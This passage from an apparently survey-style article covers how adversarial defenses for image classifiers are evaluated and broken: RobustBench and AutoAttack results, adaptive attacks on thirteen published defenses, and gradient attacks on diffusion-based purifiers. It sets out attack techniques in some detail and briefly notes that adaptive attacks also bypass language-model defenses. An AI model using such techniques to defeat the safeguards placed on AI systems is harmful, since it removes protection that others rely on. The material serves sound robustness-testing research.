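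As of April 2026, other attacks had reduced the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack for 16 of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track. Twelve of them dropped by less than 0.4 points. The other four, which dropped by 2 to 11 points, were the two MeanSparse models, the differential-equation model and the defense by Xiao and colleagues, all of which had unusual components. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best known attack on conventional adversarially trained networks. However, the leaderboard records no stronger attack for most entries, and a model keeps its AutoAttack figure if nobody has attacked it further.

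### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

VanillaBench, Bunzel's July 2026 study, compared all 186 models in the four attack tracks with ordinary classifiers. It ranks models by their AutoAttack figures alone, so it still puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to a similar ordinary network |
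|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs. It is still approximate, since Bunzel could match only 90 models to an ordinary network of the same design and used a related design for 94 others.

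The strongest models lose less clean accuracy, but they still trail ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track trail the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points on average, and the ten most robust ImageNet models trail by 13.1 points. The smallest gap in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is 4.3 points, for a system that blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Bunzel also found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

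### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network now in first place, also asked how far this kind of progress could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of this form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E. In terms of accuracy, the formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality.

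Reaching the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. That is hundreds of millions of times more computation than their best model needed, so the ceiling is extrapolated from far outside the data. The formula was more useful closer to the data, where it indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%.

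To find out what might cause a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members labeled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 labeled the attacked versions too. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They counted the other 727, 7.3% of the test set, as invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognize. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model.

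The often-quoted figure of about 10% comes from a different calculation, which assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the model got right, though the raters never saw those images. Under that assumption, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The raters also mislabeled more than a tenth of the 2,629 originals, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The study had only three raters, all from the research team, so its estimate is rough at best.

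Still, part of the remaining gap on this benchmark probably comes from a flaw in the test. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The share of invalid images may depend on the model, since earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

### Should the field rely on a standard attack?

Before RobustBench, RobustML collected designers' claims and relied on volunteers to attack them, but Croce and colleagues report that too few did. A standard attack gives every model at least one serious test by someone other than its designers, and makes the results comparable. In RobustBench's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, the organizers argue that attacks designed for one defense are time-consuming, by definition not standardized, and mostly unnecessary if the leaderboard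 has suitable entry rules. One CIFAR-10 entry supports this, although it is a weak model with only 44.73% clean accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 32.64%, and a proof shows that the true value is at least 32.24%.

The main objection to AutoAttack is that designers can tune their defenses to a fixed attack, even unintentionally. If they try many variants of a defense and publish the one with the best AutoAttack score, this favors any change that hinders those four attacks, whether or not it removes errors. Croce and colleagues foresaw the problem, so they invited outside attacks. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Testers could also vary the attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles its own combination of attacks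 instead of using four picked by hand.

More than half of the 186 models compete on CIFAR-10 at a single budget, 8/255, and a high rank there is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes, other distance measures or rotated images. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy.

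The entry rules also exclude many of the defenses that are hardest to test, including randomized models and most systems that clean images with diffusion models. The organizers exclude these defenses because AutoAttack may greatly overestimate their robustness, but designers can still run the attack and publish the score.

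## Designing an attack for a particular defense

A fixed attack can't test every defense, so evaluators often have to design one for a particular defense. In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense has been fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to scoring a model on held-out test data, which is informative only if the developer stops adjusting the model afterwards.

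Running many standard attacks doesn't meet this definition. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned those attacks and their default settings on earlier defenses, so they may fail against a new defense even if it has many errors. Copying an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense has the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no free lunch" rule: for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

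An adaptive attack doesn't have to use new techniques. For example, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a set of networks trained to disagree with each other, which their designers had tested with only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48.4% to 26%, using 250 steps cut it to 10%, and attacking each image three times cut it to 7%. PGD seemed to work poorly on the remaining images, so Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and follows the decision boundary back toward the original. Repeating this attack a few times cut accuracy to 0%.

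### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they found each attack, including their failed attempts. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Read the paper and the code, and work out exactly what the defense does to an input.
2. Find the component that is supposed to stop attacks, if necessary by testing the components one at a time.
3. Form hypotheses about why the designers' own attacks failed.
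4. Write one simple loss that measures progress toward the attacker's goal.
5. Optimize it with ordinary gradient steps, and add complications only if those fail.
6. Check that the attack has converged, study its failures and return to step 3.

They used this method on a classifier that combines three networks, computes four scores per class from ten random samples, and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Only one of the four scores differed much between classes. Running PGD on that score alone, with 100 samples instead of ten, cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier still rejected 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

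Minimizing the detector's own measure was slow and didn't work. The CIFAR-10 model took its input from an inner layer of an ordinary pretrained network, so Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its values at that layer matched those of a picture from another class. Because the classifier and the detector both relied on these values, the attack fooled both every time.

### Thirteen defenses

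Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Each had to illustrate an idea clearly, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they included only one. The 13 are therefore not a random sample of published defenses. They reported results for every defense they selected.

Carlini writes that only three of the 13 papers had no adaptive attack, and that breaking all the defenses took two months. Twelve of the teams that designed the defenses confirmed the results, and the other didn't reply.

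The table gives accuracy under attack unless it says otherwise.

| Defense | Data and budget | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd (noise-based detector) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | MNIST, 55 pixels | Over 75% | Median attack needs 14.8 pixels |
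| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR (networks of mixed precision) | CIFAR-10, 0.1 originally, then 0.031 | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Temporal dependency (speech detector) | No limit on the change | Low attack success | 100% attack success |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
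| ME-Net, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | ImageNet | 49% of attacks detected | 0% detected, under 1% accuracy |

Tramèr and colleagues don't give an original figure for the generative classifier at this budget. They were checking whether the original tests were adequate, and didn't try to reduce every defense's accuracy to zero. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images and averages the predictions, had 43.9% accuracy under attack. The same network had 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all of its robustness came from its training.

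### k-Winners-Take-All: a network full of jumps

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make a network's gradient useless to an attacker. Their rule, k-WTA, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1 become 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If the third value rises by 0.02, they become 5, 0, 3.02 and 0. The next layer weights each position differently, so a tiny change to the input can make the output jump.

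Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth substitute for such a network, and they argued that BPDA would fail because the errors of any substitute would build up from layer to layer. They tested the defense against PGD with 20 to 40 steps and against a transfer attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that they did not test it against a black-box attacker who has the training data and can query the model.

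Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then plotted the model's output along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient reflects only the flat stretch around the current image, but comparing outputs at points several jumps apart can reveal the overall slope.

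Their attack therefore estimated the average slope over a wider area. It sampled 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 at each of 100 steps, or about two million samples per image. This reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0% on an ordinarily trained k-WTA network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone leaves more than 40% accuracy on a network of the same design, so adding k-WTA removed almost all of that robustness. AutoAttack had only partly broken this defense. The argument about smooth substitutes didn't matter because the attack didn't need one.

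### Asymmetrical adversarial training: the wrong loss

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) describes a defense with one detector for each class, trained to accept genuine pictures of that class and reject altered pictures of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the model rejects the input if that label's detector gives it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defense to withstand attack.

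The designers' attack first made the classifier choose a wrong label, then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. Suppose the classifier labels a cat as a dog. The attacker needs the dog detector to accept the picture, but if the horse detector has the highest score, the attack uses up its budget raising the horse detector's score.

The second version has no separate classifier and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack used the highest wrong score as the loss to maximize and ignored the correct class's score, so even a perfect optimizer could fail. For a cat image, if the cat detector gives 3 and the dog detector gives 1, raising both by 5 increases the loss from 1 to 6, but the model still answers "cat".

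Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t in advance. For the first version, they maximized

z_t − (largest other logit)

until it passed a small threshold, and from then on maximized the score of detector t. They ran 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the detectors set to refuse 5% of unaltered pictures, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on the second version reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

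### Turning a Weakness into a Strength: too many goals at once

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector that checks for two properties of genuine pictures: random noise rarely changes the model's answer, and a gradient attack can change it in a few steps. An adversarial picture just past the decision boundary is sensitive to noise, while one far past it takes many steps to change. They argued that an attacker who removed one of these signs would create the other. In the worst case on ImageNet, their detector detected 49% of attacks while flagging 20% of genuine pictures.

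The defense's original evaluation used an attack that added up four loss terms: one for causing a wrong label, one for stability under noise, and two for being easy to attack again. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient steps could satisfy all four at once and suspected that the wrong-label term would dominate.

They also noticed that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and 32% with the margin loss, though success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few points at most. The gap arose because the code used the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident answer than on an uncertain one. The defense also used this code to count attack steps. The designers said they had left out the sign on purpose.

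Tramèr and colleagues replaced the four terms with a search along a line. They ran 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to find an adversarial picture x′ that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then looked at mixtures of x′ and the original x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

If x′ is within the budget, so is every mixture of x′ and the original image. Mixtures near x′ are too far from the boundary and those just past the boundary are too sensitive to noise, but one in between often passes both checks.

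Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per picture and sometimes missed the right one, which could be below 0.0001. A faster binary search moved toward the original if the picture was too hard to attack again, and toward x′ if noise changed the classifier's answer. Fourteen halvings narrowed α to within 0.0001. If a picture failed both checks, the search started again with a new x′. This attack cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

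### Which lessons held up in later breaks

Tramèr and colleagues report that their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' adaptive attacks. They also describe six more specific themes.

| Advice | Example from the 13 defenses |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defense or something close to it | The Fourier defense's designers attacked only the classifier. With the filter included, the attack changed about as few pixels as on an undefended model |
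| Target the part that matters | The error-correcting code defense had numerically unstable steps. Removing them and changing the loss cut accuracy below 20% |
| Choose an objective that is easier to reach | Matching the logits of a genuine picture from another class got 83% to 90% of attacks past The Odds are Odd |
| Make sure that a higher loss means a better attack | The designers' loss for asymmetrical training could rise without changing the label |
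| Try different ways of optimizing | Sampling a wider area broke k-WTA |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | ME-Net with adversarial training kept 32%, less than adversarial training alone |

An attack can work without following all of these rules. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, but the attack's loss used the average of their probabilities. This broke the fourth rule, because the average can favor a label that loses the vote. The attack still reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

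Most of this advice worked again in 2024, when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a model that adds noise to copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. The rule for combining predictions was masking the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that copy and used the resulting images against the real model. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging over the noise reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps, more samples and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error.

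Zimmermann and colleagues also followed this advice in 2022, when they broke a detector by matching the features of a genuine image. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks get past language-model defenses too.

### Skill, comparison and when to stop

The result depends on the attacker's skill, but a weak attacker can only make the defense look better than it is, as long as the altered inputs stay within the budget. Skilled attackers tend to reach similar results. Two teams that began work on the 2024 defense separately reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 11.3% and 13.8%, and combining their attacks reduced it to 10.9%. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, wrote a program that searches combinations of known techniques. It reduced k-WTA's accuracy to 2.31% even without the method that had already broken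 that defense.

Adaptive attacks also make defenses harder to compare, because each defense faces a different test. A standard attack doesn't test every defense equally well either. AutoAttack is close to the best known attack on most adversarially trained networks, but on the 2024 defense it left accuracy about 50 points higher than the best known attack did. Ranking defenses by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, as RobustBench does, is fairer, though some defenses will have been scrutinized more than others.

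Choosing a starting attack has similar problems. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that comparisons between attacks often use mismatched models, unchecked code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks gradient-based attacks under equal conditions, but an attacker still has to adapt the top-ranked attack to the defense.

The hardest objection is that critics can always tell a designer to try harder. Carlini and colleagues tell designers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker, but nobody can run that test. Tramèr and colleagues had to decide when to stop attacking asymmetrical adversarial training, which still had 11% and 37% accuracy. They thought these figures were close to the defense's true robustness for four reasons. The defense was simple, their attacks were simple, and using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy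 by only one more point. Attacking the detectors with no limit on the size of the perturbation also produced recognizable objects, as it does with other robust models. This last reason now looks weak, because the 2024 defense also produced recognizable objects and had little robustness.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer a better answer, which is to plant errors in a model and check whether the designers' attack finds them. If the attack misses them, a critic can reject the evaluation without breaking the defense, just as a mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line without showing that the theorem is false. Zhang and colleagues found that the original attack on the 2024 defense passed this test only 60% of the time, which was enough reason to distrust the claimed accuracy. Designers whose attack fails have a specific fault to fix. Passing doesn't prove the claimed accuracy,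 but it is evidence they can show a critic who simply asks for more effort.

No adaptive test can replace a proof, but one is sufficient to support a provisional estimate of robustness if it meets these conditions:

- The designers built the final attack after their last change to the defense.
- They explain which component should stop attacks, and they tried attacking both the full defense and a version with that component replaced.
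- The adaptive attack does clearly better than standard ones. For Mixup inference, the designers' adaptive attack left about 57% and a standard one left 63.4%, which Tramèr and colleagues considered a warning sign.
- The attack passes the usual checks for convergence, gradient masking and planted errors, and the reported accuracy counts the worst result for each image.
- Other people can get the code and the trained model. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 study spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them.

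The attack needs checking too. In the first version of their 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in a row and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures and used a separate program to test them against the original pictures and the original defense.

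## Testing defenses that clean the input, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

A designer can defend a classifier by cleaning its input. The defense applies a function g to each picture, and an ordinary classifier f labels the result. If g removes the attacker's change and keeps the content, f gets a normal picture. One purifier can protect many existing classifiers without retraining them, and unlike adversarial training, it isn't tied to one type of attack.

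The weakness of this approach is that g is part of the model the attacker faces. An attacker who knows about it solves this problem:

maximize L(f(g(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

To beat the defense, an attacker needs a change to the input that survives the cleaning or makes it go wrong. A designer who computes adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and then cleans them has only tested a transfer attack.

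### Rounding, compression and patchwork

Bit-depth reduction rounds each color value to one of a few levels. With eight evenly spaced levels, neighboring levels are about 36 steps apart on the 255-step scale, so rounding often removes a change of 8 steps. But if a value is within 8 steps of the halfway point between two levels, an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can push it across, and the rounded value then jumps by about 36 steps, more than four times the budget. If values are spread evenly, about 44% are close enough for this to work, and the attacker can't change what the rest round to.

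JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. This rounding prevents attackers from using ordinary gradients. Shin and Song replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and bypassed the defense entirely, according to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's own tests on ImageNet, a classifier given JPEG-compressed images kept 5.19% accuracy against perturbations of size 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255.

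Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested both methods and two more elaborate ones. Total-variation minimization discards random pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each patch with a similar one from a collection of clean pictures. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong attacks from an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defense. They credited its strength to its randomness and lack of a derivative. Athalye and colleagues got around both with EOT and BPDA and reduced accuracy to 0%.

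Later defenses used generative models, which learn what ordinary pictures look like. PixelDefend predicts each pixel from the ones before it and moves the picture toward more probable values. The PixelDefend paper reported 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack it tried, but Athalye and colleagues measured only 9%. They only partly broke Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under their attack.

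### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove random noise in many small steps. DiffPure cleans a picture like this:

1. Scale the picture down slightly and add random noise: √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
2. Remove the noise step by step with the diffusion model, which also adds a little fresh noise along the way.
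3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure adds noise until the picture is a tenth of the way to pure noise, which makes α about 0.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 41 steps on the 255-step scale, much larger than the attack's maximum change of 8. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together, but too much noise erases the object in the picture, so they had to find a compromise. Their proof concerns whole distributions. As Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD*, it does not guarantee that a particular picture returns to its original class.

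With a standard classifier, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Nie and colleagues used 512 test images because the attack was slow.

### Why the first gradients were poor

To compute an exact gradient, the attacker applies the chain rule from the last denoising step back to the first. This requires the values that the network computed inside every step, so 100 steps need about 100 times as much memory as one. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB of memory.

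Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier with the adjoint method, which keeps only the final picture and recovers the earlier ones by solving a second equation backward, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient would be exact if the solver took infinitely small steps, but with steps of ordinary size, the recovered pictures differ from the ones the purifier produced, and the errors build up.

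Lee and Kim instead computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purifier, since a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. They then tested the resulting pictures on the real purifier. These gradients are also approximate, but they worked much better. The figures below are all for DiffPure with the same classifier design at 8/255.

| Attack, with EOT | How the attacker got gradients | Accuracy |
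|---|---|---|
| BPDA | A simple substitute for the purifier | 81.40% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened purifier | 63.60% |
| PGD | Shortened purifier | 46.84% |

Better gradients lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. This left accuracy 16.8 points lower than under AutoAttack, which its designers consider unreliable for randomized models.

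Li, Sun and colleagues (*ADBM*, 2024) later computed exact gradients with checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed. Using 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, they measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 45.83%. Doubling the steps gave 46.16% and doubling the draws gave 45.64%, so the attack had probably converged. The 45.83% is best compared with the 51.13% that Lee and Kim had measured for DiffPure with a larger classifier than the one in the table, so the stronger attack lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

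### Errors that the weak tests hid

Other purifiers lost even more. GDMP guides the image toward the original input during denoising to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested it with two measures of similarity to the input, and also without guidance.

| Version of GDMP | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD, shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull toward the input | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pull based on squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
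| Pull based on structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

An attacked input contains the adversarial change, so pulling the cleaned picture toward that input brings the change back. A designer who relied on BPDA would have seen clean accuracy rise by six points with almost no loss of measured robustness, and would have chosen the least robust version.

Nie and colleagues also reported that DiffPure and adversarial training worked better together. Lee and Kim found the opposite for two adversarially trained classifiers. One kept 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% with a purifier that used DiffPure's usual amount of noise, and 52.97% when the purifier used twice as many noise steps.

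BPDA did badly against these defenses because its simplest form assumes that the purifier returns nearly the same picture. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far pictures moved. Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were 1.08 from the originals in ℓ2 distance, and purified ones were 3.64 away. The purifier must therefore have moved them by at least 2.56 on average, more than twice as far as the attacker had. These distances also contradict the intuitive explanation that purification restores the original picture.

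Liu and Wei attribute the measured robustness to shrinkage and randomness. When they fixed the purifier's random noise, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs to about a quarter of its radius, which reduces the effect of any attack. When the noise varied, it affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between inputs did. They argue that this randomness masks gradients and that EOT doesn't fully remove the masking. They cite another team's test in which controlling the randomness lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 16.8%. That attacker has more power than one who must guess fresh random noise, so 16.8% doesn't replace the 46% figure, but it suggests how much of DiffPure's robustness depends on chance.

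### DiffBreak and attacks outside the budget

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenge the idea that a diffusion model always pulls images back toward ordinary ones. They prove that a gradient attack on the full system effectively targets the diffusion model rather than the classifier. The attacker steers the denoising toward an adversarial output.

*DiffBreak* also criticizes tests that purify each attacked picture only once. Suppose the classifier gets an attacked picture right 70% of the time, depending on the purifier's noise. A single trial will probably count as a success for the defense, but an attacker who can submit the picture ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one error. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *DiffHammer* and add that averaging gradients over all random draws can weaken an attack, so they aim their attack at the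 draws that are easiest to fool.

Kassis and colleagues also designed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across broad areas of the picture instead of adding fine speckle. The result looks more like a natural picture, so a denoiser is less likely to remove the change. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran this attack on two standard purifiers: a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. Accuracy was 0.0% with both, in three trials of 64 images each.

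This attack limits its changes with a measure of how similar two pictures look rather than an ℓp norm, so its result does not refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255. It does count against Nie and colleagues' broader claim that DiffPure can protect against unseen types of attack. Their evidence was that DiffPure had 55.0% accuracy under an attack that bends the picture slightly, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes. They computed DiffPure's figure with the adjoint method.

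### Compression that invents detail

Räber and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion about some purifiers. They studied neural networks that compress and rebuild images, including some trained to make the result look realistic. When compression removes the texture of leaves, for example, a realistic model fills in plausible new leaves. They attacked the networks with white-box PGD and four adaptive attacks. Two of the adaptive attacks used BPDA, one with the identity function and one with a network trained to imitate the compressor. The third was designed to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible, and the fourth computed gradients at a different realism setting from the one the defense used.

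| Compressor, before an ImageNet classifier | Accuracy at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

CRDR and MRIC each have an adjustable realism setting, so comparing settings within each model mostly isolates the effect of realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the extra resistance, since the compressors are deterministic and have usable gradients, and the imitation network did not remove the difference.

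However, the resistance is only partial. Even the best figure at 4/255 is below the 46.7% average for ImageNet models on RobustBench. They tested MRIC only with PGD, and their attacks used ten steps by default, although many attacks need hundreds to converge. Their results are a good reason to study realistic compressors further, but a longer attack could reduce the figures substantially.

### Purifiers of 2026

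Designers now usually acknowledge the earlier failures and run stronger tests, but the headline figure doesn't always come from the strongest one. Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, repeatedly adjusts the picture toward a blend of what a diffusion model recovers at different noise levels. Its basic version kept 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with EOT that approximated the gradient using one step of the purifier. Its accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process.

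A second version, which also uses a learned model of adversarial changes, kept 87.50% accuracy under the full AutoAttack test and 90.10% under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. The AutoAttack result would be almost 14 points above the top model on RobustBench, but it comes from 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. AutoAttack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness by about 17 points compared with PGD.

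Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, hide parts of a picture and adjust the picture until a model can reconstruct the hidden parts well. Their best version kept 62.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 200-step PGD with 20 random draws and exact gradients, and 75.83% under AutoAttack. They use the AutoAttack figure to argue that their method beats adversarially trained networks, the best of which kept 63.35%. But they write that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. If they used the PGD figure instead, their method would be about one point behind the best adversarially trained network rather than 12 points ahead.

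Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, NADD, adds much more noise than DiffPure and steers the result to be neither too close to the input nor too far from it. It needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so exact gradients fit in memory, and it cleans an ImageNet picture in about a second. They report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. Models on RobustBench average 46.7% at that limit, so the claim can only hold for a narrower comparison.

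### What to demand of a purification result

A reader should look for these things before accepting a purifier's robust accuracy:

- **Gradients through the whole purifier.** Checkpointing makes exact gradients possible when memory is short. If the designers used a shortened purifier or another approximation, they should compare it with exact gradients on at least a few images.
- **PGD with EOT as well as AutoAttack.** The headline figure should be the lower of the two, and the designers should show that more steps and more random draws no longer reduce it.
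- **The classifier's accuracy under attack without the purifier.** If the classifier is already adversarially trained, the purifier may be making it worse.
- **A stated number of submissions.** If an attacker can try the same picture ten times, the test should count it as broken when any of the ten attempts succeeds.
- **Enough images.** With 512 images and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a two-point lead over another purifier means little.
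- **Tests that match the claim.** A claim about 8/255 needs attacks within that budget, and a claim about unseen attacks needs several other kinds, each with the best available gradients.

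## Testing randomized, ensemble and test-time adaptive defenses

Random noise accounted for part of DiffPure's measured robustness, and many other defenses also draw fresh random numbers for every input. Attackers can counter this randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), but it requires much more computation. An EOT attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 200 for ordinary PGD.

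### How many draws an attack needs

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, use a result from optimization theory to explain how noise slows an attack. On a smooth loss with a single peak, the gap between the attacker's loss and the best possible loss shrinks after T steps roughly in proportion to

1/T + σ/√T

Here σ is the size of the gradient noise. Averaging k draws divides σ by √k, so the second term becomes σ/√(kT), which depends only on the total number of gradient computations. Real networks have more complicated losses than the formula assumes, but it suggests why extra steps can partly replace extra draws. Restarts are a poor replacement, because every new run follows gradients that are just as noisy. The original evaluation of ME-Net, one of the 13 defenses broken in 2020, relied on restarts. Tramèr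 and colleagues consider restarts insufficient if each step ignores the randomness.

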